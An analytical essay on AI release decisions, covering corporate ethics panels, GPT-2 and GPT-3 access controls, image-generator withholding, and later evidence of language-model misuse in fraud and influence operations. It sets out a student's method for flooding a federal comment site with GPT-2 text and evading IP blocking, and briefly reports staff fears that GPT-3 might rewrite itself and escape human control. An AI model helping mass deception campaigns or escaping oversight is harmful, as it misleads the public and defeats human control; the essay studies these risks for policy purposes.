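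This method works well when a customer asks for one thing in one place. It is much harder to apply to a language model, which the same person might use to write a poem and a phishing message. Iced Tea faced a simpler version of the problem when Google Cloud considered software to check whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment. Andrew Moore, who ran Google Cloud's AI business, said that managers might use it against union organisers and repressive governments might use it to track dissidents (Kahn, 2022, *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires 'Iced Tea' and 'Lemonaid'*). Google was wary of building it, even though its intended purpose was harmless.

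In 2021, Google's council allowed research on large language models to continue "cautiously" but ruled that nobody could launch one without a full review under the company's AI Principles. It did not specify what a model had to achieve to pass. By the end of 2022, LaMDA had been through 11 reviews, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

That year, reviewers approved most projects on condition that the teams adopted their suggestions. They also weighed the harm of not launching a product, such as a diagnostic tool that might help patients. As a result, the panels usually changed products rather than stopping them.

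### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

A company's internal review can also hold back criticism. In 2020, Google wanted Timnit Gebru to retract a paper, saying the research was not rigorous enough.

The paper discussed language models' tendency to produce abusive and racist text, absorb social biases and confuse fact with fiction. Google named much the same risks when it presented LaMDA in May 2021, so it probably did not consider the subject far-fetched, though this does not settle whether the paper was rigorous. The Verge reported that many people in AI saw the firing of Gebru and her colleague Margaret Mitchell as censorship of their work.

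Google did not attribute its objection to the Advanced Technology Review Council. It later referred to a "research review process", which seems to have been largely separate from the panels for products and deals. Still, the dispute is relevant to how far those panels should be trusted. Reviewers who can block the release of a dangerous model may work for managers who want embarrassing papers to stay unpublished, and outsiders need such papers to judge whether a model is dangerous.

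In its 2021 update, Google mentioned only that "a prominent researcher" had left. It added that it had since made its research reviews more consistent and transparent, and had assigned HR specialists to review some sensitive departures.

### Whether a company can judge itself

Rights activists told Reuters that companies should not make such far-reaching decisions alone. They argued that an internal committee cannot be truly independent and that competition discourages companies from explaining the committee's decisions. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe thought transparent and independent committees might work better than any other solution, but he considered them unrealistic and preferred outside oversight.

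The companies replied that they would welcome clear regulation, which they compared to safety rules for cars, as long as it was flexible enough to keep up with new technology. They also said that behaving responsibly was in their financial interest. Francesca Rossi, who co-chaired IBM's board, told Baram (2021), in *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics*, that selling a lawful product was bad for the company if it would damage clients' trust.

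Rossi's argument is stronger for harms to clients than for harms to everyone else. A bank that buys a biased system can complain or change supplier, but a person whose voice someone has imitated may have no dealings with the company that made the software. The company also has less reason to worry about a harm that nobody is likely to trace back to it.

The credit-scoring decision is good evidence that insiders could sometimes refuse a profitable line of business, but weaker evidence of how often they did. The companies' ethics chiefs supplied the examples, and a company has little reason to volunteer cases in which its executives overruled a panel. A manager can also rewrite a recommendation before it reaches the people who decide, as reportedly happened with Google's chatbot Bard in 2023.

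In 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* described as a source of impartial guidance. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of employees demanded her removal over her views on transgender people, gay people and immigrants, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council just over a week after forming it.

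The council had not yet met, but one of its members, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, described its plans in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*. The members were going to spend a day, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them, looking for weaknesses in a face recognition policy Google had drafted. They might have found mistakes that insiders had missed, but they could hardly have supervised hundreds of reviews a year in so little time. Bryson does not mention any power to refuse a product.

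Google still decides internally whether to release its models. According to Google (2026), a forum at Google DeepMind approves releases. A separate council on advanced AI includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board.

### Panels compared with a small leadership group

A company's leaders could still make the final decision after a panel's review. Microsoft's most important cases went to its senior executives, and Google's went to a council made up mostly of executives. It is therefore more realistic to compare leaders who decide after a formal review with leaders who decide without one, as Google's may have done with Meena.

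Formal review gives later reviewers better records. Google kept a library of past cases, and Microsoft's staff searched earlier decisions before sending a new case to the panel. But these records were internal. OpenAI had no formal review panel when it withheld GPT-2, yet it published far more about its evidence and reasoning than Microsoft did about two years of debate over Custom Neural Voice.

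Precedents also make decisions more consistent. After Lemonaid's ruling on credit scoring, a salesperson knew not to spend months on another such deal. Microsoft used the controls on Custom Neural Voice as a template for restricting its face recognition services in 2022. The Meena team had no comparable guide to what executives would accept. However, reviewers may keep applying an old ruling after the technology has changed, and Google said it regularly revisited its precedents for this reason.

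An employee who disagreed with a panel could hope that someone more senior would hear the case. LaMDA's developers had no one more senior to turn to because the company's leaders had themselves refused the release, and Shazeer and De Freitas eventually resigned. Neither arrangement gave people whom a product might harm a formal way to appeal.

Panels could decide familiar questions quickly, as when Google Cloud refused the credit-scoring request in a matter of weeks. New questions could take far longer. Discussion of Custom Neural Voice lasted more than twice as long as the nine months OpenAI took to release all of GPT-2. A long review can hold a product back without anyone formally refusing it. It gives reviewers time to design protections like the check on the actor's voice, but it also lets them avoid deciding what would be safe enough.

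## Partial access: GPT-3 and the image generators of 2020 to 2022

Microsoft could enforce its conditions on Custom Neural Voice because it kept the model on its own servers. OpenAI used the same arrangement in June 2020 to sell access to GPT-3, a language model with more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, without publishing the weights. Over the next two years, OpenAI, Google and Meta also withheld the weights of their best image and video generators and gave potential harm as a reason. In August 2022, however, the London start-up Stability AI published a comparable image generator for anyone to download.

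### How hosted access works

In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane points out that people can copy a weights file as information and use it as a tool. A company that hosts a model lets people use it without letting them copy the weights. He compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. Laboratories that make DNA to order work in a similar way, and have to check that a customer is not assembling a biological weapon.

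The company needs two sets of controls. One governs who may use the model, for what purpose and how often. The other prevents people from altering the model or building a copy, because anyone who could do that would escape the first set.

Some controls on use are technical and others are procedural. A company that does not want its language model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could turn away customers who plan to offer diagnoses. The second method leaves the model's medical knowledge available for other purposes, and the company can change the rule later without retraining.

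Hosted access is a partial veto on release. It is more precise than the staged release of GPT-2 because a company that hosts a model can allow poetry and forbid spam, while OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. A hosting company can also charge for every request, which makes its motives harder to judge.

### DialoGPT and the missing script

Microsoft had tried a different kind of partial release in November 2019 with DialoGPT, a chatbot based on the design of GPT-2. Its researchers trained it on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. They removed replies containing any of a long list of offensive terms and excluded many forums, but the chatbot still sometimes produced abuse.

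Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) published the training code for DialoGPT and the weights of three versions, the largest with 762 million parameters. They withheld the decoding script, a short program that turns the model's predictions into sentences. Without one, DialoGPT only gives the probability of each possible next word. In a footnote to *DIALOGPT*, they gave "occasional toxic outputs" as the reason for withholding the script. Microsoft let people it invited try a demonstration with controls on toxicity.

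The restriction conflicted with another of the researchers' aims. Zhang and colleagues wrote that a major reason for releasing the model was to let others study its offensive and biased replies, which requires generating some.

By 6 January 2020, about nine weeks after the release, Microsoft was listing several outside programmers' replacements for the missing script on DialoGPT's code page. The project's main page, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), links to a ten-line version by Hugging Face. Microsoft said it was working on a method to prevent toxic replies and told readers to stay tuned. It has since stopped maintaining the code page, which still describes the script as available by invitation only.

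Shevlane uses DialoGPT to argue that releasing partial information about a model cannot limit people to good uses, because they will either know too little to use it at all or know enough to use it for anything. He allows that someone determined enough to find a replacement script might be more responsible than average, but considers this a very imprecise form of control.

Microsoft's decision probably did more for its reputation than for the public. The company directed people to the missing part, which it would hardly have done if it had been seriously worried about how strangers would use the chatbot. On the same page, it disclaimed responsibility for anything the model produced with other people's scripts.

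### GPT-3 from private beta to open sign-up

OpenAI announced GPT-3 much more quietly than GPT-2. "Cameron", a senior staff member who had helped plan GPT-2's release, told Shevlane that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for some months because of worries about progress towards human-level AI. OpenAI then tried to make the paper dull by filling it with graphs and analysis. The authors announced it on Twitter in May 2020, with no post on OpenAI's website.

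Hosted access to GPT-3 began as an internal service at OpenAI. Researchers built it around January 2020 so that colleagues could send requests to the model, because they learned more about their large models when more colleagues tried them. According to Cameron, people soon realised that it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, which Cameron said gave the company "a slight incentive to try and make some money". "Robin", a member of the policy team, saw the service as "some unfinished business from GPT-2".

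OpenAI opened the service to selected outside customers on 11 June 2020 in a trial known as a private beta. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the first two months would be free. Customers' software sent requests to the model through an application programming interface, or API.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights:

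1. The income would help to pay for its research, safety and policy work.
2. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used them.
3. It could respond to misuse more easily, because it could still change who had access.

The second reason is a good one for offering hosted access but not for withholding the weights, because a company can host a model and also release its weights. Only the third concerns harm. OpenAI said that releasing the models through an API "feels inherently safer", but it had little evidence for this at the launch.

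### The conditions for using GPT-3

Developers with access to GPT-3 could experiment with it, but they needed OpenAI's approval before launching an application. Reviewers asked who would use the application, how risky it was and what the developer would do about misuse. They also asked how open-ended it was, since a program that lets people generate unlimited text on any subject is especially easy to abuse.

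According to Shevlane, OpenAI considered some of the proposed uses generally safe, such as picking out the keywords in a passage. It banned others, including spam, and judged the rest individually, including tools that wrote social media posts. OpenAI did not want developers to build chatbots that would discuss any topic, but its documentation suggested that one limited to mathematics would probably be acceptable. A developer could keep a chatbot to one subject by putting a few sample answers before each user's question, including one that declined to discuss an American election. GPT-3 would tend to continue the pattern.

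OpenAI staff sometimes asked a developer for test accounts and tried to make the finished product misbehave, but they could not read everything GPT-3 wrote. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using the model, and it was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI therefore built programs to look for particular kinds of text, such as political propaganda.

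Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI did not mind if a researcher showed GPT-3 to friends or quoted it in a paper, but did not want the same researcher to put the model on a screen at a public lecture and ask it about Muhammad. Cameron found it very difficult to draft terms for these less formal uses that allowed the first kind and forbade the second.

OpenAI also limited how much text GPT-3 could produce in one reply. Staff expected propagandists to want long texts because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. They later tested longer outputs with a few customers and found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) concluded that short posts that draw attention to misleading content might be the greater risk. In 2019, Zelikman had made a similar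 argument about short fake comments. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could test and drop its assumption more easily than if it had published the weights.

OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, after 17 months, and credited progress with safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better (OpenAI, 2021). Developers in supported countries could then sign up and start immediately, though OpenAI still reviewed their apps before launch. The same day, it published a list of forbidden content, including hate, harassment, malware and political campaigning. It banned sexual content because its system could not reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable examples.

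OpenAI never said how good the safeguards had to be before it would end the waiting list. It later explained that it had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. Outsiders could not check this because only OpenAI could see how all its customers were using the model. The secrecy mattered less than it would have if OpenAI had released the weights, because OpenAI could have brought the waiting list back.

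### Whether GPT-3 was a case of veto

GPT-3 clearly meets two of the four conditions for a release veto. It worked, and potential harm was among OpenAI's reasons for restricting it. The other two conditions are that someone inside the company wanted a wider release and that someone with authority refused.

No one at OpenAI is reported to have pressed for the release of GPT-3's weights in 2020. The reported dispute was over whether even hosted access was too dangerous. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Karen Hao's book about the company, describes safety staff who thought it was, partly because GPT-3 could write computer code. They worried that such a program might eventually rewrite itself and escape human control. OpenAI launched GPT-3 anyway and, according to the guide, largely overruled their later requests for tighter controls. A study guide is a weak source for events inside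 a company, but Cameron's account of the delayed paper also suggests that some staff were uneasy.

The researchers' custom of publishing models might still satisfy the second condition, as it did for GPT-2. But the custom was weaker at OpenAI by then, and there was a new reason to ignore it, since a company that wants to sell access to a model has an interest in keeping the weights even if the model is harmless. Shevlane acknowledges that the arrangement may have emerged mainly as a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus.

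Several of the controls served both purposes. By default, users could see only the model's five most likely choices for the next piece of text, and OpenAI limited how many requests they could make. Both measures made it harder to train a rival model on GPT-3's output, which protected both the restrictions on use and OpenAI's sales. Limits meant to discourage spam also turned out to help customers control their spending.

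The best evidence that concern about harm affected the decisions is that some restrictions cost OpenAI money. It kept would-be customers waiting for more than a year and refused to support whole categories of product, such as open-ended chatbots and campaign tools. Fear of bad publicity may also have contributed to these choices.

In other decisions, OpenAI put business first. In September 2020, it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products (OpenAI, 2020). It also sold access to the model while scholars were still testing it for bias. In an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, a journalist asked Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team whether it made sense to sell access before the testing was finished. She replied that it was a fair point and that "maybe that should change for future models".

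On balance, OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights mainly for business reasons, though it also had a sincere safety argument for doing so. There is too little evidence to call that decision a veto. The term better fits OpenAI's refusals to allow particular uses of the model, at least where its sales staff would have liked the business.

### GLIDE and DALL·E 2

OpenAI faced the same choice with programs that generate images from text. In December 2021, its researchers described GLIDE, a 3.5-billion-parameter image generator. They withheld that version because they thought it would let people with little skill make convincing disinformation and deepfakes.

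OpenAI did publish the weights of a smaller version, GLIDE (filtered), with 300 million parameters. Before training it, OpenAI removed pictures of people, violent images and some hate symbols from the data. The model was bad at drawing people because its training data contained hardly any. Filtering the data is a more precise protection than making a model smaller, since it removes a particular ability. But it also prevents the model from drawing harmless portraits, and someone with enough pictures of people could partly undo it by training the model further.

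For DALL·E 2, a much better image generator that it announced in April 2022, OpenAI combined filtered data with hosted access. Bouchard (2022), in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2*, explains the work on the training data:

- Software removed violent and sexual images.
- This changed how often different groups of people appeared in the remaining pictures, so the researchers gave some images more weight during training to correct the balance.
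- Another program found near-identical images and removed the duplicates, which made the model less likely to memorise and reproduce them.

OpenAI also checked users' requests and uploaded pictures, and limited how many images each person could make, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*. It tried to stop the model from producing realistic likenesses of public figures. In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) adds that OpenAI asked the first users not to share photorealistic pictures with faces while it studied the model's biases.

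Access widened much faster than it had for GPT-3. OpenAI (2022) gives the main steps:

| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|
| April | 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users |
| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waiting list |
| July | More than a million people, in a paid trial |
| September | Anyone who signed up |

In November 2022, OpenAI began letting developers build DALL·E into their own products. By then DALL·E had more than three million users, who made over four million images a day (OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022)).

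OpenAI gave some evidence for the first expansion. Jang reported that users had made over three million images and that the company had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those they downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags. Even if users had shared every image, that would mean fewer than 1,500 flags and about 450 confirmed violations. But OpenAI had chosen the first users because it trusted them, and its detection system can't have caught everything. The figures were therefore a poor guide to how a million people it hadn't chosen would behave, though they were a reasonable basis for admitting another thousand people a week.

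In a document about DALL·E 2's risks, OpenAI warned that merely demonstrating the technology "could motivate various actors to increase their investment" in similar systems, an indirect harm that no filter could prevent. Howard had pointed to the same drawback in remarks about GPT-2.

### Imagen, Parti and the video generators

Google and Meta did not offer even hosted access when they announced their generators in 2022. Google announced two image generators, Imagen in May and Parti in June, and a short-video generator, Imagen Video, in October. Meta had announced a video generator, Make-A-Video, a week earlier. Solaiman classes Imagen as fully closed, the most restrictive of her categories, because the public could read about it but not use any part of it.

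| Model | What the company withheld | Stated reason | Condition for later release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | The full model | Convincing disinformation and deepfakes | None |
| DALL·E 2 | The weights, and at first open access | Misuse, bias and the need to learn from early users | Growing confidence in the safety system, for wider access only |
| Imagen | Code and a public demo | Misuse, and stereotypes learned from unfiltered web data | Further safeguards |
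| Parti | Models, code and data | Bias, offensive content and misuse | Further safeguards |
| Imagen Video | The model and its source code | Biases that are hard to detect and filter | Until the company had reduced these problems |
| Make-A-Video | The model | The need for more analysis and testing | Once each step was safe; public access was the eventual aim |

Google's researchers said that part of Imagen's training data came from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images known to contain pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In early tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting occupations. The researchers planned to look for a way to share the model that balanced the value of outside scrutiny against the risks of unrestricted access.

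OpenAI withheld the full GLIDE mainly because malicious people might misuse it. Google put at least as much emphasis on harm to well-meaning users, who could ask for a picture of a doctor and receive a stereotype. A company cannot solve that problem by vetting its customers, so the problem is a better reason to improve a model than to restrict who may use it.

The reasons also differed in how far outsiders could check them. Outsiders could confirm the claim about LAION-400M, since the collection was public and independent researchers had already documented its contents. They could download GLIDE (filtered) and see how badly it drew people. Anyone with a decoding script could use DialoGPT's weights to confirm that it could be offensive. DALL·E 2's users could probe its filters, but only OpenAI knew how often people broke the rules.

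Outsiders could not measure the biases of Imagen, Parti or Imagen Video, because they had only the researchers' descriptions and selected samples. Solaiman warns that developers sometimes show only animals or human silhouettes, which reveals little about how a model depicts people. Google published more than 1,600 test prompts with Parti, but other developers could use them only to test their own models, not Parti.

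Meta gave the vaguest reason for withholding its model, since almost any company could say that it needed to test a new one. But it trained Make-A-Video entirely on public image and video datasets and named them in its paper, so a well-funded group could inspect the data or try to build something similar. Google gave more specific reasons for withholding Imagen Video, but trained it partly on internal data, which made it harder to replicate.

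None of the companies named a test that a model would have to pass. "Further safeguards" could mean a better filter in a month or a new model in several years. Google's condition for Imagen was particularly puzzling because the problem came partly from data that Google had chosen. OpenAI had shown with GLIDE and DALL·E 2 that a developer could filter its data before training, though filtering would not have removed every stereotype.

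In November 2022, Google said it would add Imagen to AI Test Kitchen, the app it had built for LaMDA. Users would design a city or a dancing monster by choosing from a narrow range of words. Google thus considered this form of access safe enough about six months after announcing the model, but it did not publish the weights or explain what had changed.

These cases meet the first and last conditions for a veto, but nobody has reported a dispute inside Google or Meta over releasing the models, so they are best treated as possible vetoes. Revenue is a less likely explanation than it was for GPT-3, since neither company was selling access to an image generator. Reputation is more likely, because both companies were well known and a single offensive picture with a Google or Meta watermark could have made news.

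### Stability AI's opposite decision

Stable Diffusion did much the same job as DALL·E 2, but it was small enough to run on a good home computer. Researchers in Munich and at the video software company Runway developed it with computing power from Stability AI. In August 2022, Stability let a group of testers use the model on its servers and gave the weights to selected researchers. On 22 August it released the weights to the public.

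Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder, argued that most people would use the model well and that it was condescending of other companies not to trust them. He did not think a few large companies should control such a useful technology, and he believed users were responsible for using it ethically and legally. He also argued that openness would let outsiders study the model, improve it and adapt it to languages and cultures that American companies neglected.

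Stability's licence still prohibited uses such as harassment, discrimination and deliberate disinformation, and the published software included a filter for sexual images. But anyone with a little programming knowledge could switch the filter off. The company could not see what people did on their own computers, so the licence mainly let it object to abuse that others had discovered.

Mostaque's argument about the benefits was sound. Hosted access left researchers dependent on OpenAI's permission, and no outsider could examine Imagen. His argument about risk was weaker, because even if nearly everyone behaves well, a few people with unlimited use of a model can do a lot of damage.

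That January, Shevlane had already questioned whether publishing AI systems spreads power. Someone who downloads a model can use it freely but has no say in how others use it. He also doubted that weaker groups always gain most from new tools. If everyone could buy handcuffs, for example, police officers would still benefit most because the law allows them to make arrests. He argued that users would have collective influence over AI only if some public body helped set the rules for access.

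This is a good objection to treating openness as a form of democracy, but it also applies to hosted access. In 2022, OpenAI wrote its own rules and its users had no vote on them. Shevlane suggested that governments could set standards for access, or that an independent organisation could host models from many developers and decide who could use them. Neither existed for image generators, so the practical choice was between control by the developer and almost no control.

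Stability also lost control of its release schedule when, according to Solaiman, somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the company first offered hosted access. She concludes that a developer planning a staged release needs to prevent leaks and put protections in place from the start. OpenAI had shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with a handful of institutions under contract without a known leak, but the risk grows with each additional recipient.

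The leak did Stability little harm because the company was about to publish the weights anyway. If the trial had revealed a serious danger, however, Stability could have closed its own service but could not have stopped people from using the leaked model.

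## Did the forecasts of text misuse come true?

OpenAI and Stability AI disagreed about how people would use a model that anyone could download. Anyone has been able to run at least the smallest GPT-2 since February 2019, so there are now seven years of evidence about text generators. People eventually used language models in all four ways OpenAI had feared: to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. But no large-scale misuse of GPT-2 itself has come to light. Most known cases involve much stronger models, and the effect on audiences is often small or unknown.

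### What a forecast has to get right

Anyone who vetoes a release on grounds of harm is making a forecast. "Somebody will misuse this" is a safe prediction about almost any technology, so it cannot justify much by itself. A forecast that could justify a veto has to answer five questions:

1. What harm will people do with the model?
2. Who will do it?
3. How much will the model add to the harm they could do already?
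4. When will it happen?
5. Would withholding the model change any of this?

A company could answer the first four correctly and still achieve nothing with a veto, if the culprits can use something else.

In 2019, OpenAI's staff were specific about the harms and the likely culprits, but not about how much the model would add to those harms. They also did not say when they expected the harms, though withholding a finished model only makes sense if the danger is fairly close. They admitted that determined groups could build a copy.

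It is hard to check such a forecast because a withheld model leaves no direct evidence. If no harm follows, either the veto prevented it or there was nothing to prevent, and outsiders cannot tell which. They have to rely on substitutes:

- the same model after a later release, such as the full GPT-2 from November 2019, though by then the public has had some warning
- a close copy, such as OpenGPT-2, though fewer people may know that it exists
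- a successor, such as GPT-3 or the models behind ChatGPT, though a stronger model can do harm that the withheld one could not

### The first year after GPT-2

OpenAI's monitoring in 2019 found discussion of misusing GPT-2 but very little actual misuse. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how it could help with spam and phishing, which depend on sending huge numbers of messages, most of which fail.

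The full model then became public, which allowed a better test. Six months later, in May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that OpenAI's researchers had seen fewer experiments with misuse since the spring of 2019 and no successful ones. They had also asked professional threat analysts about governments and other skilled groups, and the analysts had noticed no change in the kinds of operation that might benefit from a language model.

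The analysts suggested that these groups had little reason to invest. Nobody had convincingly shown that a model wrote better propaganda than existing methods, and it was still hard to control what a model wrote about. Models were also unreliable. Even if a social media bot makes sense 99% of the time, somebody still has to read every post to catch the other 1%. OpenAI's researchers expected later models to overcome these problems and attract more interest, but did not predict when.

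This is reasonable evidence that GPT-2 did not lead to widespread amateur spam. It is weaker evidence about governments, whose best operations the analysts might have missed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) also states that no misuse emerged during the staged release, but it cites OpenAI for this, so it is not independent evidence.

### Max Weiss's thousand comments

Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard student, gave the best demonstration of what GPT-2 could do. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), he had been studying how advocacy groups influence policy. US agencies must invite public comments on many proposals, and Weiss realised how easily a bot could flood the websites that collect them.

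As his target he chose a proposal by Idaho to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, describes the steps:

1. He downloaded 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 states and replaced the names of places, programmes and governors with Idaho's.
2. He fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on them, using code that another programmer had published for free.
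3. The model wrote 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of these and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.
4. Between 26 and 30 October 2019, a program on his old laptop submitted all 1,001 to the federal website.
5. When the comment period ended, he told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

His comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 that the agency received. The website began blocking his laptop after 897 submissions, so he routed the remaining 104 through computers in Seattle and Frankfurt, which were not blocked. Some comments contained substantial arguments about cost and paperwork, while others described personal experiences, including 35 years as a social worker.

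Weiss then tested whether people could recognise the fakes. He recruited workers on Mechanical Turk and kept the 108 who could spot obviously machine-written comments. Each of them judged 20 comments from a pool of 100, half written by the bot and half by people. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance, even though Weiss had offered a bonus for accuracy.

The result depends on his having selected the better half of the comments he read. Selecting 1,001 comments took little work. Reading everything the model had written, at ten seconds per comment, would have taken about 500 hours and yielded some 86,000 usable comments. A small lobbying firm could afford that. It could also skip the reading and accept that about half its comments would be poor.

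Simple programs could already produce fake comments in large numbers, so GPT-2 mainly made them harder to detect. The Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments during the 2017 net neutrality dispute, which Zelikman had cited in his warning about fake popular support. According to Weiss, more than 21 million of these came from programs that swapped one phrase for another. Weiss's GPT-2 comments lacked the repeated format that had exposed the earlier fakes.

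The experiment raises doubts about the decision to withhold GPT-2's larger versions. Weiss used the 124-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had considered safe enough to publish on the first day, and he finished six days before the full model came out.

Weiss had shown that the attack was possible, but not that anyone wanted to carry it out. Schneier on Security's *Grassroots Bot Campaigns Are Coming* (2021) predicted that people who fake public support would adopt GPT-3, as they had earlier adopted faxes and emails. The prediction is plausible but difficult to check, because agencies can't count generated comments they don't recognise.

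### What OpenAI caught people doing with GPT-3

Hosting GPT-3 let OpenAI see much more of how people misused it. In March 2022, OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of people or groups who were trying to misuse the model. Their purposes ranged well beyond influence operations, the type of misuse OpenAI had studied most closely.

OpenAI had designed its rules and detection mainly for misleading political content and malware written with Codex, its code-writing model. It then encountered spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had given both less prominence than influence operations in its first risk assessments.

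OpenAI's 2019 list included spam, so the company had named the right harm but underestimated how common it would be. Racist role-play fits the list less well, because OpenAI had worried about abusive posts aimed at other people, whereas someone who role-plays with a chatbot may have no audience.

These mistakes affected the safeguards, such as the ineffective limit on the length of GPT-3's replies. Restrictions designed for the wrong harm can inconvenience honest customers without hindering those who misuse the model. OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

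The review cannot establish that spam was more common than propaganda in the wider world, because OpenAI published no breakdown of the hundreds of cases. OpenAI had also screened its customers, and a competent propagandist had good reason to avoid a service whose owner was looking for propaganda. The review is better evidence that OpenAI's staff, who had studied the subject for years, were surprised by what they found on their own service.

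### Fraud, spam and impersonation since ChatGPT

Criminals began to sell access to language models soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Malla* (2024) examined 14 such services and 198 related projects. The first advertisement appeared on a hacking forum on 12 April 2023, and the number of listings grew from two to 12 that July and August. About 42% of the services and projects offered to write phishing emails and 17% to create scam websites. Malicious code was the most common offer, at 93%, and OpenAI had not listed it among its fears for GPT-2.

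Such advertisements show what criminals thought they could sell, but they don't measure how many people the criminals harmed. The harm from phishing is easier to measure because researchers can send test messages and count the responses. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey of the field, summarises a 2024 experiment with emails that seemed to come from inside the recipients' organisation. Those written by a language model worked as well as those by professional writers. In 2023, researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write personalised messages aimed at more than 600 British Members of Parliament, which showed how cheaply one person could tailor a fraud to hundreds of targets.

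Two OpenAI reports describe how fraud gangs use ChatGPT. *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes in detail a gang that targeted men in Indonesia. The gang bought social media advertisements for a fake dating agency, aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist replied to the men and passed them on to human operators, who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to pay for a series of "missions". The gang also used ChatGPT to prepare daily reports that listed how much it hoped to take from each victim.

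Another gang offered to recover money that people had already lost to fraud. It invented at least six law firms, impersonated real lawyers and used a website that imitated the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime. It also used ChatGPT to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. OpenAI had predicted this kind of impersonation, but the gang used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from its victims. In 2019, OpenAI had listed better translation among the benefits of models like GPT-2.

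The losses are uncertain. OpenAI thought the Indonesian fraud probably had hundreds of victims a month. The gang's messages suggested an income of thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this or work out how much the gang would have made without ChatGPT. It considered the advertisements a key reason the fraud attracted victims.

National or global trends are even harder to attribute to AI. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analysed scam text messages posted on Reddit. Scams that try to draw the recipient into a conversation, such as romance scams and messages supposedly sent to a wrong number, rose sharply between 2022 and 2023. The timing fits the arrival of ChatGPT, but the researchers could not tell machine-written messages from human ones, and they noted that scam operations still rely on human labour. A rise in posts may also partly reflect people becoming more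 willing to report scams.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. This is limited reassurance, because a person who asks about a suspicious message protects one household, whereas a single message from a gang may go to hundreds of people.

### Influence operations since ChatGPT

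OpenAI had worried most about propaganda and has kept looking for it. Its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, described ten cases of misuse, including comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines and covert campaigns with possible links to Russia and Iran. By October, the company had reported on more than 40 networks in 20 months, counting fraud and hacking as well as propaganda. It repeatedly found people adding AI to methods they already used.

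These counts show that propagandists use language models regularly. OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, to estimate how far a campaign has spread. A campaign scores 1 if it stays on one platform and reaches nobody new, and 4 if it gets into the mainstream media. The table gives the ratings from OpenAI's February 2026 report and two later ones, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

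| Campaign | What its operators used ChatGPT to write | Known reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", Argentina | Articles and comments defending a Russian accused of leading a cult | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post, but some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| "No Bell", Africa | Articles praising Russia and criticising Western countries | About 3,000 followers for its largest known Facebook page, but articles on several news sites | Low 4 |
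| "Fish Food", linked to the Russian network Rybar | Social media posts in several languages | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets in one batch | High 3 |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs", from China | Comments criticising US technology and trade policy | Little or no visible response | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, promoted from Russia | Posts advertising a supposed think tank | Few views for most posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for related Telegram channels | Low 3 |

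The two campaigns with the highest ratings placed misleading machine-written articles in real news outlets, as OpenAI had feared in 2019. Many of the African articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he existed. But an editor who does not check whether an author exists might also have printed the articles if a person had written them.

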